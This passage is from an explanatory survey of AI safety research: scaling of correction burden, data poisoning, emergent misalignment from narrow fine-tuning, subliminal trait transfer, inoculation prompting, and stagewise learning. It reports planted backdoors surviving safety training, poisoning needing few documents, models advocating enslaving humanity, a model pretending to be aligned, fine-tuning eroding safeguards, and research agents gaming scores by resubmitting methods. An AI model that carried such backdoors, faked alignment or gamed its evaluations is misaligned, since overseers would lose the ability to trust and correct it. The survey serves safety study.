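where $N$ is the model's capability, which Canale measures here by the number of parameters, and the constants $a$ and $\alpha$ differ from risk to risk. Canale compares the burden with a budget that grows in proportion to $N$. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, a model 100 times larger needs 10 times the effort, so correction takes a tenth of its former share of the budget. If $\alpha$ is 1, the share stays the same. If $\alpha$ is 1.5, the larger model needs 1,000 times the effort and the share grows tenfold. Canale calls this last case alignment debt, because no budget of this kind can keep up with it forever.

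The threshold depends on how the safety budget grows. Under the Chinchilla rule, training tokens grow in proportion to the parameter count $N$, so pretraining compute grows roughly as $N^2$. A developer who set aside a fixed share of that compute for safety could handle exponents up to 2. Canale's threshold of 1 is more cautious.

The exponent also depends on the training method and the test, not just on the risk. In a preregistered reanalysis of public data, Canale found that the compute needed to make small text classifiers resist automated attacks grew as $N^{0.60}$, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.78. When the training used a weaker kind of attack, no model reached the target, so there was no exponent to estimate.

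The main experiment, also preregistered, used the Qwen2.5 models. For each size, Canale trained a small set of added weights, kept the original weights fixed, and counted the examples needed for the failure rate to meet the target and still meet it at the next check. A run also failed if the model lost more than two points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Each example takes compute in proportion to the model's size, so the exponent for compute is one higher than the exponent for the number of examples. In the table, an interval entirely below 0.9 means that scaling helps, and one entirely above 1.1 would mean alignment debt.

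| Risk | Target | Exponent for compute (interval) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | at most 10% | −0.05 (−0.58 to 0.33) | scaling helps |
| Stated risky dispositions | at most 5% | 0.48 (0.30 to 0.65) | scaling helps |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with the user's stated view) | at most 55% | 0.89 (0.52 to 1.27) | undetermined |
| Planted backdoor, trigger known | at most 10% | 1.01 (−0.15 to 2.17) | undetermined |
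| Planted backdoor, trigger unknown | at most 10% | none | undetermined |

The truthfulness result is weaker than it looks. The largest model gave only 12% false answers before any correction, so it had little left to fix. When Canale instead set the target at half of each model's own error rate, the exponent rose to 0.57 and the interval became too wide to support a conclusion. The result for stated dispositions held up under the same check. Both results also held in a second model family, Qwen3, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, but there the conclusion about dispositions depended on the smallest model.

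For sycophancy, the single planned run at 72 billion parameters seemed to show the burden rising steeply. Canale added two more runs, and neither showed the rise. The exponent fell to 0.83, but its interval was still too wide.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Canale planted a backdoor in each of five models, ranging from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Safety training removed it at every size with 128 to 256 examples that included the trigger. When the examples lacked the trigger, safety training removed the backdoor at only one size, even with 4,096 examples. Visible failures therefore took fairly few examples to correct, but the hidden one usually remained. Canale notes that the experiment's design may have contributed, because the backdoor was in frozen weights that safety training could counteract but not edit.

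The results for false answers, stated dispositions and sycophancy concern only which of two written answers a model prefers. A model that picks the modest answer to a question about power may still behave differently when it has tools and a task, and the dispositions it shows in a test may depend on whether it recognises the test. The burden also left out the effort of finding the failures. Canale makes no claim about current frontier models.

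### Why fits on small models can run low

Canale proves a result about extrapolation that does not depend on the Qwen data. Suppose the total burden is a sum of power laws with different exponents, one for each kind of failure. The local slope, meaning the slope of the curve on log-log axes at a given size, is then an average of the exponents, weighted by each failure's share of the burden:

$$\frac{d\ln B}{d\ln N} = \sum_r w_r \alpha_r, \qquad w_r = \frac{a_r N^{\alpha_r}}{B}$$

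As $N$ grows, the failures with the largest exponents make up more of the total, so the slope rises. A straight line fitted to small models therefore underestimates the burden for every larger model.

A simple example is

$$B = N^{0.5} + 0.01\,N^{1.2}$$

where $N$ is in units of the smallest model's size.

| $N$ | First term | Second term | Total burden | Local slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.51 |
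| 100 | 10 | 2.5 | 12.5 | 0.64 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 631 | 731 | 1.10 |

A line through the first two points has a slope of 0.55 and predicts a burden of about 155 at $N = 10{,}000$, but the true value is 731, nearly five times as much. The true slope passes 1 at about $N = 2{,}700$, and beyond that point correction takes a growing share of the budget, so a developer relying on the line would wrongly conclude that scaling keeps helping.

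At the smallest size, the problematic term makes up 1% of the burden, which few experiments could detect. The bridges that Sibly and Walker studied failed in much the same way. If testers miss the fastest-growing failures, the fit will be even lower.

The Qwen data show some sign of this. Canale's test for a rising slope was positive for false answers and for stated dispositions, although the result for false answers is no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests. For dispositions, the exponent was 0.48 over all sizes but 0.71 from 3 billion parameters up, and an exploratory fit gave a local slope of 0.99 at 72 billion parameters. The burden may therefore be growing as fast as the budget at the largest sizes.

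The proof assumes that the terms are positive and the exponents fixed. Some failures might level off or vanish as models grow, in which case small models would overstate the future burden. The burdens of different failures may not simply add up either. In the Qwen experiment, training against false answers also lowered the share of risky dispositions by 16 points on average. But if the assumptions hold, any error in the exponent estimated from small models is an underestimate, so an exponent above 1 would be a reliable warning and one slightly below 1 would be weak reassurance.

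### Poisoned training data

Poisoning means adding malicious documents to a model's training data to plant a behaviour such as a backdoor. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed *share* of the data. Larger models train on more data, so on this assumption the attack gets harder as models grow.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that an attacker needed a nearly constant number of poisoned documents, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Someone who had measured this number on the smallest model and assumed that the attacker needs a fixed share of the training data would have overestimated the number needed for the largest by a factor of about 20, and the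 error would keep growing with the data.

The assumption of a fixed share was more a convenient way to set up experiments than a regularity. The near-constant number is better supported, but only over the range measured. Souly and colleagues planted fairly simple behaviours, and further training on clean data somewhat weakened one of them. Their result also does not show what happens in models well above 13 billion parameters, where an attacker would have most to gain.

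### Consistent and inconsistent failures

A forecast of how often a model fails leaves open what the failures are like. A model could fail because it steadily pursues the wrong goal, or because it is erratic and pursues no goal at all. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the two separately by giving the same model the same task at least 30 times in most experiments. Bias is the error in its average answer, and variance is the scatter of its answers around that average:

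$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

They call the share of the total error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes are entirely random.

Two models can have the same error rate and very different error-incoherence. Suppose both are wrong 30% of the time on multiple-choice questions with four options. One always fails on the same 30% of questions and picks the same wrong option each time it is asked a given question, so its variance and error-incoherence are both 0. The other gets every question right 70% of the time and otherwise picks a wrong option at random. Under squared error, one of three measures that Hägele and colleagues tried, the second model has a bias term of 0.12 and a variance of 0.48, so its error-incoherence is 80%.

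They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge questions, on fixing bugs in real software, and on questions about AI risk. The clearest result was that errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was partly because harder questions take longer. But on the same question, longer attempts were also more incoherent than shorter ones, though about equally accurate.

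The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions and tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, although Hägele and colleagues describe the second trend as noisy. They also trained small models to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As these models grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance, which means they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

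Averaging several answers reduced the variance, as statistical theory predicts. But an AI system that acts in the world often can't undo its actions and try again, so averaging may not be possible where it is most needed.

Hägele and colleagues predict from these results that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents and will be less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. The evidence is limited, partly because stronger models have since replaced the ones they tested. A higher share of variance in the error also does not mean more failures, since the total error can fall at the same time. A small consistent error could also do more harm than a larger erratic one.

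Hägele and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They did not investigate why long reasoning makes errors more incoherent. Their method needs a known right answer to define bias, so for open-ended safety questions they could measure only how much the answers varied. They also believe that their tasks had well-specified objectives. A model trained on a badly chosen objective can learn it perfectly and still do the wrong thing every time, and they worry that this kind of bias would come to dominate as models improve and the other errors shrink. A model with a hidden goal could also answer every question in their tests correctly, because nothing in those tests would have given it a reason to do otherwise.

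## Rules of thumb about fine-tuning

Developers rely heavily on fine-tuning to shape a model's dispositions, but they have no formula for predicting its side effects. Experiments have found exceptions to three common assumptions: that training on a narrow task changes a model's behavior only on that task, that data with no bad content teaches no bad behavior, and that further training on harmless data leaves a model's safeguards intact.

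### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 Python coding tasks in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws that the user had not asked for and gave no warning. *Nature* published a version of the study in January 2026. According to Nature Asia's press summary, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. One answer proposed that AI should enslave humanity. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

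Two control datasets help to narrow down the cause. As Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment*, models did not become broadly misaligned when trained on secure code, or on the same insecure code when users had asked for it for a legitimate purpose such as teaching. Betley's team suspected that models learn what the answers imply about the assistant, because hiding a flaw in code suggests malice unless the user wanted the flaw.

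The 20% figure comes from eight questions that the team chose after seeing the answers, because they found those answers interesting. On 48 preregistered questions the rate was 6%, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. The lower figure is the better guide to what developers should expect.

Training on subjects other than code can also cause emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced it with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurd advice. Misalignment also appeared in a version of GPT-4o without safety training, and in reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found misalignment rates between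 17% and 35% across four models and three subjects. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan, Woodruff and colleagues got emergent misalignment even from harmless answers that expressed unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

Fine-tuning on insecure code does not reliably make models misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on such code twice each, using different random seeds (the starting values for the random choices in training). Only two models became misaligned both times, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Misalignment tended to rise with size (a correlation of 0.67), but size accounted for less than half of the variation between models.

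The apparent threshold of 200 billion parameters may apply only to insecure code. Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and others in which models with as few as 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study by Chua and others in which Qwen3-32B had a rate of about 42% after training on bad medical data and 0% after training on insecure code. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) found that the same insecure-code fine-tuning made some checkpoints from a model's pretraining more misaligned and others slightly safer.

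Stopping training early often helps, because misalignment tends to appear after the model has mostly learned the task. In five of the seven runs where Schreiber and Goldstein saw misalignment, they could have stopped when the model had learned at least 90% of the task and showed no significant misalignment. But the last safe point ranged from step 8 to step 36 out of 40, and for one model it moved from step 24 to step 12 when only the random seed changed, so a developer would have to find it again in every run.

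Repairing a misaligned model also looked easy at first. Wang and colleagues trained one on about 120 examples of secure code, and its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. Training it instead on correct health advice, which was unrelated to the original fault, lowered the score to 0.5%. They warned that this kind of retraining might not work for other kinds of misalignment.

Dubiński and colleagues then tested such repairs with questions that resembled the bad training data. For models trained on insecure code, they asked for the answer as a Python string. For models trained on insecure code that users had requested, they presented the question as material for a class.

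| Training | Model | Misaligned answers, standard questions | Misaligned answers, with a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chat answers | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chat answers | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% good chat answers | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code that users requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |
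| Insecure code, then 10,000 good chat answers | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.41% |

Mixing good answers into the training data did little except hide the problem from the standard test. Training on good answers afterwards worked much better, although 0.41% is still about one answer in 240, and requests involving Python are common. The cue had little effect on GPT-4o trained on the requested insecure code (0.3%), so this result did not transfer well even between two models from the same company.

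The old rule needs replacing with a more cautious one. Narrow training on wrong or suspicious answers can have broad effects, so a developer should test for them on unrelated questions, including some phrased like the training data. The developer still has to train the model to find out how often these effects appear.

### Clean data and inherited traits

Filtering training data can fail to keep a bad trait out of a model, as Alex Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025. They prompted a teacher model to have a trait, such as an obsession with cats, while it did an unrelated task, such as continuing a list of numbers. They then trained a student model on the numbers alone, and the student sometimes picked up the obsession. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" as an example of a student's answer about its favourite animal.

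The study, published in *Nature* in April 2026, includes a more worrying case. According to Nature Asia, the researchers trained a student model on number sequences from a misaligned teacher, after filtering out numbers with negative associations. The student still produced harmful answers. Cloud and colleagues call this subliminal learning.

Subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher model's traits from seemingly unrelated training data, happens mainly when the teacher and student are the same model, for example GPT-4.1 in both roles. This suggests that the signal consists of patterns specific to that model, which a filter for harmful content would miss. Developers often create this condition by training a model on text from an earlier copy of itself. Cloud's team found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B,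 and another team found it in Gemma-3-4B. Nature Asia notes that the traits were simple and that nobody knows how the transmission works.

The LoRA paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. If the paper is right, developers who adjust all the weights face less risk, but LoRA takes less compute and is widely used. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't check whether this explains the results for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

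Researchers have tried to predict such traits from the data before training. In one test in *From Data to Behavior* (2026), keyword and semantic searches of the data predicted that Qwen2.5-32B would show a hidden trait 0% of the time. The paper's own method predicted 23.2%, and the rate after training was 63.4%. For a smaller model, the forecast took less than a fifth of the computing time of training. A forecast that is too low by a factor of nearly three would be a poor basis for approving a dataset, but it is good enough to flag a dataset that the searches miss.

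A developer needs to know which model wrote the training data, as well as what the data contain. Filtering is still worthwhile against traits that appear openly in the text.

### Harmless training and weakened safeguards

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi et al., 2023) reported that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken safety training. The finding has held up across several kinds of model. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on school mathematics, the sentiment of sentences, and code, after which attempts to get harmful answers succeeded more often. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study in which harmless fine-tuning increased harmful answers by about 6.5% on average for one common type of architecture. According to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), training meant to improve reasoning may weaken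 safety more than other harmless training.

The damage can be much greater in unfavourable cases. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) tested three audio models. The success rate of jailbreaks rose from single digits to as much as 87% after fine-tuning on a specially selected subset of harmless recordings, so that figure is a poor guide to the effect of a typical dataset. Which recordings did the most damage depended on the part of the model that converts sound into numbers, so a developer could not assume that a list of risky data for one model would apply to another.

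There are several explanations for why fine-tuning weakens safety training. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists studies finding that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer, or a small share of the weights. Other explanations are that the much larger volume of pretraining data pulls the model back towards its earlier behaviour, or that the damage depends on how similar the new data are to the safety data. These explanations may all be partly right, but they suggest different remedies.

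*Unforgotten Safety* treats the problem as an example of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while it learns a new one, and adapts existing methods for dealing with it. One general approach, called rehearsal, mixes some of the old training examples, in this case safety examples, into the new data. The experiments with insecure code are a reason to check this remedy carefully, since models trained on a mix that included good answers looked aligned on the standard test but still showed misalignment when given the cue. Those experiments don't show whether the same happens when the rest of the data is harmless.

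So the rule of retesting safeguards after fine-tuning still holds. It has transferred well between models, largely because it does not predict how much damage fine-tuning will do.

### Asking for the unwanted trait

Tan and colleagues found a way to limit unwanted effects of fine-tuning, which they call inoculation prompting. Before fine-tuning, they add an instruction to the training examples that asks for the trait they do not want. They remove the instruction when they use the model.

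In a simple test, GPT-4.1 was trained on answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. Without inoculation, it learned both habits. When the training examples began with "You always speak in Spanish", it learned to use capitals, though less fully, and still answered in English. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" likewise greatly reduced emergent misalignment from training on insecure code, examples of cheating on tasks, and the unpopular tastes, and the models still learned the narrow task.

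Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the training answers less surprising. Suppose a model gives a suspicious answer a probability of 0.02, so its loss on that answer is $-\ln 0.02 \approx 3.9$. If the instruction raises the probability to 0.6, the loss is only about 0.5, and training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. Their controls fit this account, since an instruction with similar wording that did not mention the flaw did not help. But small changes in wording also mattered, and instructions that mentioned malice worked better than ones that mentioned only evil, which the explanation does not obviously predict.

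The method also worked on GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-32B. Tan and colleagues tried it only in fine-tuning on written examples, and they found that some later instructions, even "You write secure code", could still bring out the misalignment.

Dubiński and colleagues found more such cases. They trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography, and the model then called itself Hitler 31% of the time when a question used a particular format. Inoculation cut this to 1% or less in most runs. Putting the inoculating instruction back raised the rate to nearly 100%, and even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", often brought out the persona. A different inoculating instruction worked far better. In another experiment, training models on their own answers, which is closer to reinforcement learning, reduced the problem for GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1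 but not for Qwen3-32B.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has used inoculation prompting in its own reinforcement learning, so these results matter in practice. A developer can reasonably use the technique to reduce misalignment, but should not treat a model passing standard tests afterwards as evidence that the trait is gone.

### Fixes found by search

Anthropic researchers have also looked for fixes by trial and error. Chen, Wen and Kirchner published this work in August 2026 as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They later retitled it *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, dropping "reliably" and limiting the claim to failures that researchers already know how to measure.

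They chose ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks. For each one, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods for a small model and tested them, for up to 48 hours. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one processor. The agents' score on a benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

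A model that scored 0.40 before training and 0.91 after would have closed 85% of the gap to a score of 1.0. The agents had to improve the geometric mean of this percentage over three to five benchmarks. An ordinary average would treat closing 90%, 90% and 0% of the gap on three benchmarks the same as closing 60% on each. The geometric mean is zero in the first case and 60% in the second, so an agent could not succeed if it made no progress on one benchmark.

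For each of the ten failures, the best method also improved a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains carried over when the researchers applied methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Optimising against only one benchmark did not produce a fix that generalised. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for human researchers' ideas. This comparison overstates the agents' advantage, because the 28 humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts.

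In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had received some safety-related training but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. After training on about 2,400 of these examples, the early version scored 65% in simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, compared with 72% for the released version.

This is the best evidence so far that developers can improve behaviour without a theory of why a fix works. Like the corrections to the scaling laws, it is strong because several measurements had to agree. But Chen and colleagues say that agents have nothing to optimise against if a failure is unknown or has no benchmark, and they did not test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning afterwards. The agents also cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope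 of a lucky score.

### What a record of surprises would have to show

The three original assumptions were all reassurances about what developers did not need to check, whereas the rules that replaced them are mostly about what to check. These newer rules predict so little that a new surprise undermines them less. Developers who follow them will also catch problems that others would miss. This is enough to support the weak claim that regularities can inform some safety decisions, but not to declare a model safe.

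Checks added after each surprise can also come too late. When Anthropic investigated cybersecurity incidents involving its production models, it found no single root cause and reported that its pre-release audits had not indicated misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for those behaviours.

More predictive rules may be possible. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) measured how easily simple methods could read a type of fact from inside a model before fine-tuning. In one model, this measure predicted how well related new facts would generalise, with a correlation of about 0.92 in each of three repeats, and the relationship held across eleven models. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) attempts something similar for values, studying when training a model on some values changes its behaviour on others.

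Published surprises are poor evidence of how often the rules fail, since few people write up a fine-tuning run that did what they expected. A useful record would include every run, the expectations the developer wrote down beforehand, how bad each exception was, and whether a test or a user found it. The record would also need many runs. If a rule holds in $n$ independent runs without exception, the true rate of exceptions could still be as high as about $3/n$ at 95% confidence, so it takes about 300 runs without an exception to support a claim of fewer than one in a hundred. Even if Schreiber and Goldstein's 12 models had been a random sample, which they were not, their result of two out of 12 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 48%.

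The record would also need repeated runs of the same recipe. In the Hitler experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained ten copies of GPT-4.1 that differed only in their random seeds. Under the instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!", some copies never called themselves Hitler, while others did so up to 90% of the time. A developer who releases one copy needs to know how that copy behaves, which an average over the ten would not show.

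## Development in stages during training

Schreiber and Goldstein's models learned to write insecure code first and became misaligned later, so the researchers could often stop training before the misalignment appeared. If models usually change in a known order during training, developers could test for a dangerous change around the time they expect it, and perhaps prevent it. But if a model can change abruptly, a trend measured before the change may not hold after it.

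### What counts as a stage

A stage is a period of training in which a model handles some task in one recognisable way, and a transition is a much shorter period in which it switches to another.

Some apparent transitions come from the scoring method, as Schaeffer and colleagues showed for abilities that seemed to jump with model size. The same problem affects measurements of misalignment during fine-tuning. Researchers often have another language model grade each answer's alignment from 0 to 100, and count grades below 30 as misaligned. Suppose the grades follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and their average falls steadily during training. When the average is 60, about 0.1% of answers count as misaligned. At 50 the share is 2%, at 40 it is 16%, and at 30 it is half. A graph of these shares would make the steady decline look like a sudden onset of misalignment. *Not All Misalignment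 Is Alike* (2026) cites a finding that measured emergent misalignment shifts substantially when researchers re-score the same answers with a different judge or threshold.

Researchers often plot training steps on a logarithmic axis, which squeezes the late steps together and makes a late change look more abrupt than it was.

A transition is more likely to be real if it also appears on a continuous score and recurs when researchers repeat training with a different random seed. The best evidence is an internal component that forms at the same time and whose removal eliminates the new ability.

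### Induction heads and grokking

Induction heads meet this standard better than most examples. They depend on previous-token heads in an earlier layer, which mark each token with the identity of the token before it. The induction head attends to the token whose mark matches the current token, so in the earlier example it finds the surname marked "Dr". Neither head can do this alone, which may be why the ability appears quickly once both exist. Catherine Olsson and others described this process in 2022 and showed that it produces a small bump in the loss curve.

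Grokking, which Alethea Power and others also reported in 2022, is a more extreme case. They trained small networks on artificial arithmetic problems. The networks soon got the training examples right but kept failing on new ones. Long after the training loss had stopped showing progress, they began to get the new ones right as well. Neel Nanda and others then worked out the algorithm one such network had learned, and found that its parts had been forming gradually before the test score jumped. They could measure this progress only because they already knew what the finished algorithm looked like.

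### Counting the solutions that work

Singular learning theory offers a general explanation of why learning might happen in stages. Sumio Watanabe and his collaborators developed it as a theory of Bayesian statistics, in which a learner assigns a probability to every possible setting of the parameters and updates those probabilities as data arrive. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who applies the theory to neural networks, told the podcast host Filan in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* that standard statistical theorems assume that any change in the parameters changes the model's predictions. Neural networks break this assumption. In a common type, for example, doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights leaves the output the same.

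Some solutions have much more of this freedom than others, and the learning coefficient $\lambda$ measures how much. Take a trained network and consider all the nearby parameter settings whose loss is within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of its own. As the tolerance shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly as

$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda}$$

If the loss is $u^2 + v^2$ for two parameters $u$ and $v$, the region is a disc whose area is proportional to $\epsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$. If the loss is $(u+v)^2$, raising $u$ and lowering $v$ by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, so the region is a strip whose area is proportional to $\epsilon^{1/2}$ and $\lambda = 1/2$. In simple cases like these, $\lambda$ is half the number of directions that the data constrain. Halving the tolerance $\epsilon$ leaves about a thousandth of the volume when $\lambda = 10$, and about one part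 in $10^{30}$ when $\lambda = 100$. Researchers therefore treat a lower $\lambda$ as a sign of a simpler solution.

Watanabe showed that the probability a Bayesian learner gives to a whole region of similar solutions depends on a quantity called the free energy. Leaving out smaller terms, it is

$$F = nL + \lambda \log n$$

where $n$ is the number of training samples, $L$ is the loss of the best solution in the region and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. The probability is proportional to $e^{-F}$, so a region with lower free energy gets more of it. The first term penalises errors and grows in proportion to the data. The second penalises complexity and grows much more slowly.

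### A switch between two solutions

Suppose a network can solve a task in a simple way, with $\lambda = 10$ and a loss 0.01 above the best possible, or in a complex way, with $\lambda = 100$ and no excess loss. The part of the loss that both share cancels out, so the free energies are $0.01n + 10\log n$ and $100 \log n$. They are equal when

$$\frac{n}{\log n} = \frac{100 - 10}{0.01} = 9{,}000$$

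which gives $n \approx 104{,}000$.

| Samples | Free energy, simple solution | Free energy, complex solution |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 192.1 | 921.0 |
| 100,000 | 1,115.1 | 1,151.3 |
| 104,000 | 1,155.5 | 1,155.2 |
| 110,000 | 1,216.1 | 1,160.8 |

The simple solution has nearly all the probability at 100,000 samples and almost none at 110,000. The odds go from 100 to 1 in its favour to 100 to 1 against it within about 1,000 samples, or 1% of the data seen so far. The switch is abrupt because the probability depends exponentially on the two free energies, which both rise smoothly. The data and the learning rule do not change at that point.

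The timing of the switch is sensitive to the inputs. If the simple solution's excess loss is 0.02 instead of 0.01, the switch comes near 49,000 samples, and if it is 0.005, near 222,000. The smaller terms also matter. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) note in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* that a different prior (the probabilities assigned before any data arrive) could delay the switch or eliminate it.

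*Patterning* (2026) explains that if two solutions have the same loss, the theory favours the one with the smaller $\lambda$. The odds are roughly $n$ raised to the difference in $\lambda$, where $n$ is the number of training samples, so a difference of 2 gives odds of ten billion to one after 100,000 samples. Hoogland worries about a model that only pretends to be aligned and matches an honest one on all the training data. If the pretender had the smaller $\lambda$, more data of the same kind would make it more likely. Nobody knows which of the two would have the smaller $\lambda$ in a real system.

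All of this applies to an ideal Bayesian learner, which keeps probabilities for every setting of the parameters. Real training instead adjusts a single setting step by step to reduce the loss. Murfet told Filan that there is no rigorous justification for carrying conclusions from the ideal learner over to real training, so researchers have to check whether real networks behave similarly.

### What researchers have measured

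In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated $\lambda$ throughout the training of a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. They looked for points where the $\lambda$ curve leveled off, called the periods of change between them stages, and checked what the model had learned in each.

| Training steps | What changed in the model |
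|---|---|
| 0–900 | It learned which token tends to follow which |
| 900–6,500 | It learned common sequences of three or four tokens |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads strengthened |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed |
| after 17,000 | They found no significant change |

Runs with other random seeds divided into similar stages. This is good evidence that the $\lambda$ curve can reveal real changes in small models even when no one knows beforehand what to look for. It is weaker evidence for the theory, because the estimated $\lambda$ fell in the third stage, whereas under the standard account of stages it should rise. Hoogland and colleagues describe fully explaining such falls as an open problem.

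They also trained an even smaller network, with about 50,000 parameters, to infer a numerical rule from examples in its input. After step 40,000, it kept improving on typical examples but got worse on unusually large numbers. Someone watching only the average loss would have seen steady progress while the network became less robust.

Elliott and colleagues extended the theory to reinforcement learning and tested it on a simulated mouse searching for cheese in a grid. In one setup, the cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and anywhere in the grid in the rest. The mouse first moved up or left at random. It then headed reliably for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it could, and only later went straight to the cheese wherever it was. The estimated $\lambda$ rose quickly at each transition, as the theory predicts. When the cheese was in the corner, the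 second and third policies both took a shortest path to it, so a developer who tested only in those episodes could have approved a mouse that headed for the corner instead of the cheese.

There is less evidence from larger models. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) studied how Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, learns to close nested brackets, examining it at 154 points in its training. By disabling parts of the network, they identified 26 components involved in the task. The model acquired the skill gradually and incompletely, reaching about 60% accuracy on the harder version of the task.

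They then measured how steeply the model's predictions change when someone perturbs each component's weights. A component's steepness and importance tended to change together, with a median correlation of 0.51. But comparing a component's steepness with the *typical* component's importance gave almost the same figure, 0.50. The measure therefore mostly picked up a trend across the whole model. A developer could use it to detect that something was changing, but would not learn much about which part.

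Ji and colleagues also found a problem with the usual way of estimating $\lambda$, which moves the weights randomly around their trained values and records the loss. In Pythia-1B, the standard settings moved weights by several times their typical size, which changed the model's predictions, so the estimate no longer described the region near the trained weights. Their results come from one model and one artificial task, and the agreement between geometry and importance was much weaker on brackets in natural text.

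### Does misalignment arrive suddenly?

In a 2025 study, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and others fine-tuned models on harmful advice while training only a tiny set of added weights. At one point in training, the direction of those weights changed sharply, and the researchers linked this change to the start of broadly misaligned behaviour. If that link were general, developers could monitor the weights and stop training before the model became broadly misaligned.

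Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, looked for the same signal in Qwen2.5-14B, which they trained on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The direction of the weights changed sharply around step 200 of the first phase, but this did not coincide with the rise in misalignment, and no comparable change appeared in the later phases. Training on 40 examples of safe advice seemed to remove the misalignment, and the model then resisted further training on risky advice. Most of this effect disappeared once they made the safe answers as short as the risky ones.

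Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found a mostly smooth relationship between misalignment and training loss in models with 32 billion parameters. Each halving of the loss usually added about the same amount of misalignment. The rise in misalignment can still look abrupt over time if the loss drops quickly, as it did in some of their runs.

Schreiber and Goldstein observed the sharpest change in a large model, the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.1. The model trained on insecure code showed almost no loss of alignment up to step 8 of 40, compared with a copy trained on secure code, and then its alignment deteriorated sharply. They saved a checkpoint only every five steps, so they could not tell whether the change happened within one step or over five.

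The order of events depended on the training data. All 12 models trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned, on average after learning only 39% of the task. None learned 90% of the task without becoming misaligned. A developer who had concluded from the coding experiments that misalignment comes last would have stopped these runs too late.

### Using stages to time tests and interventions

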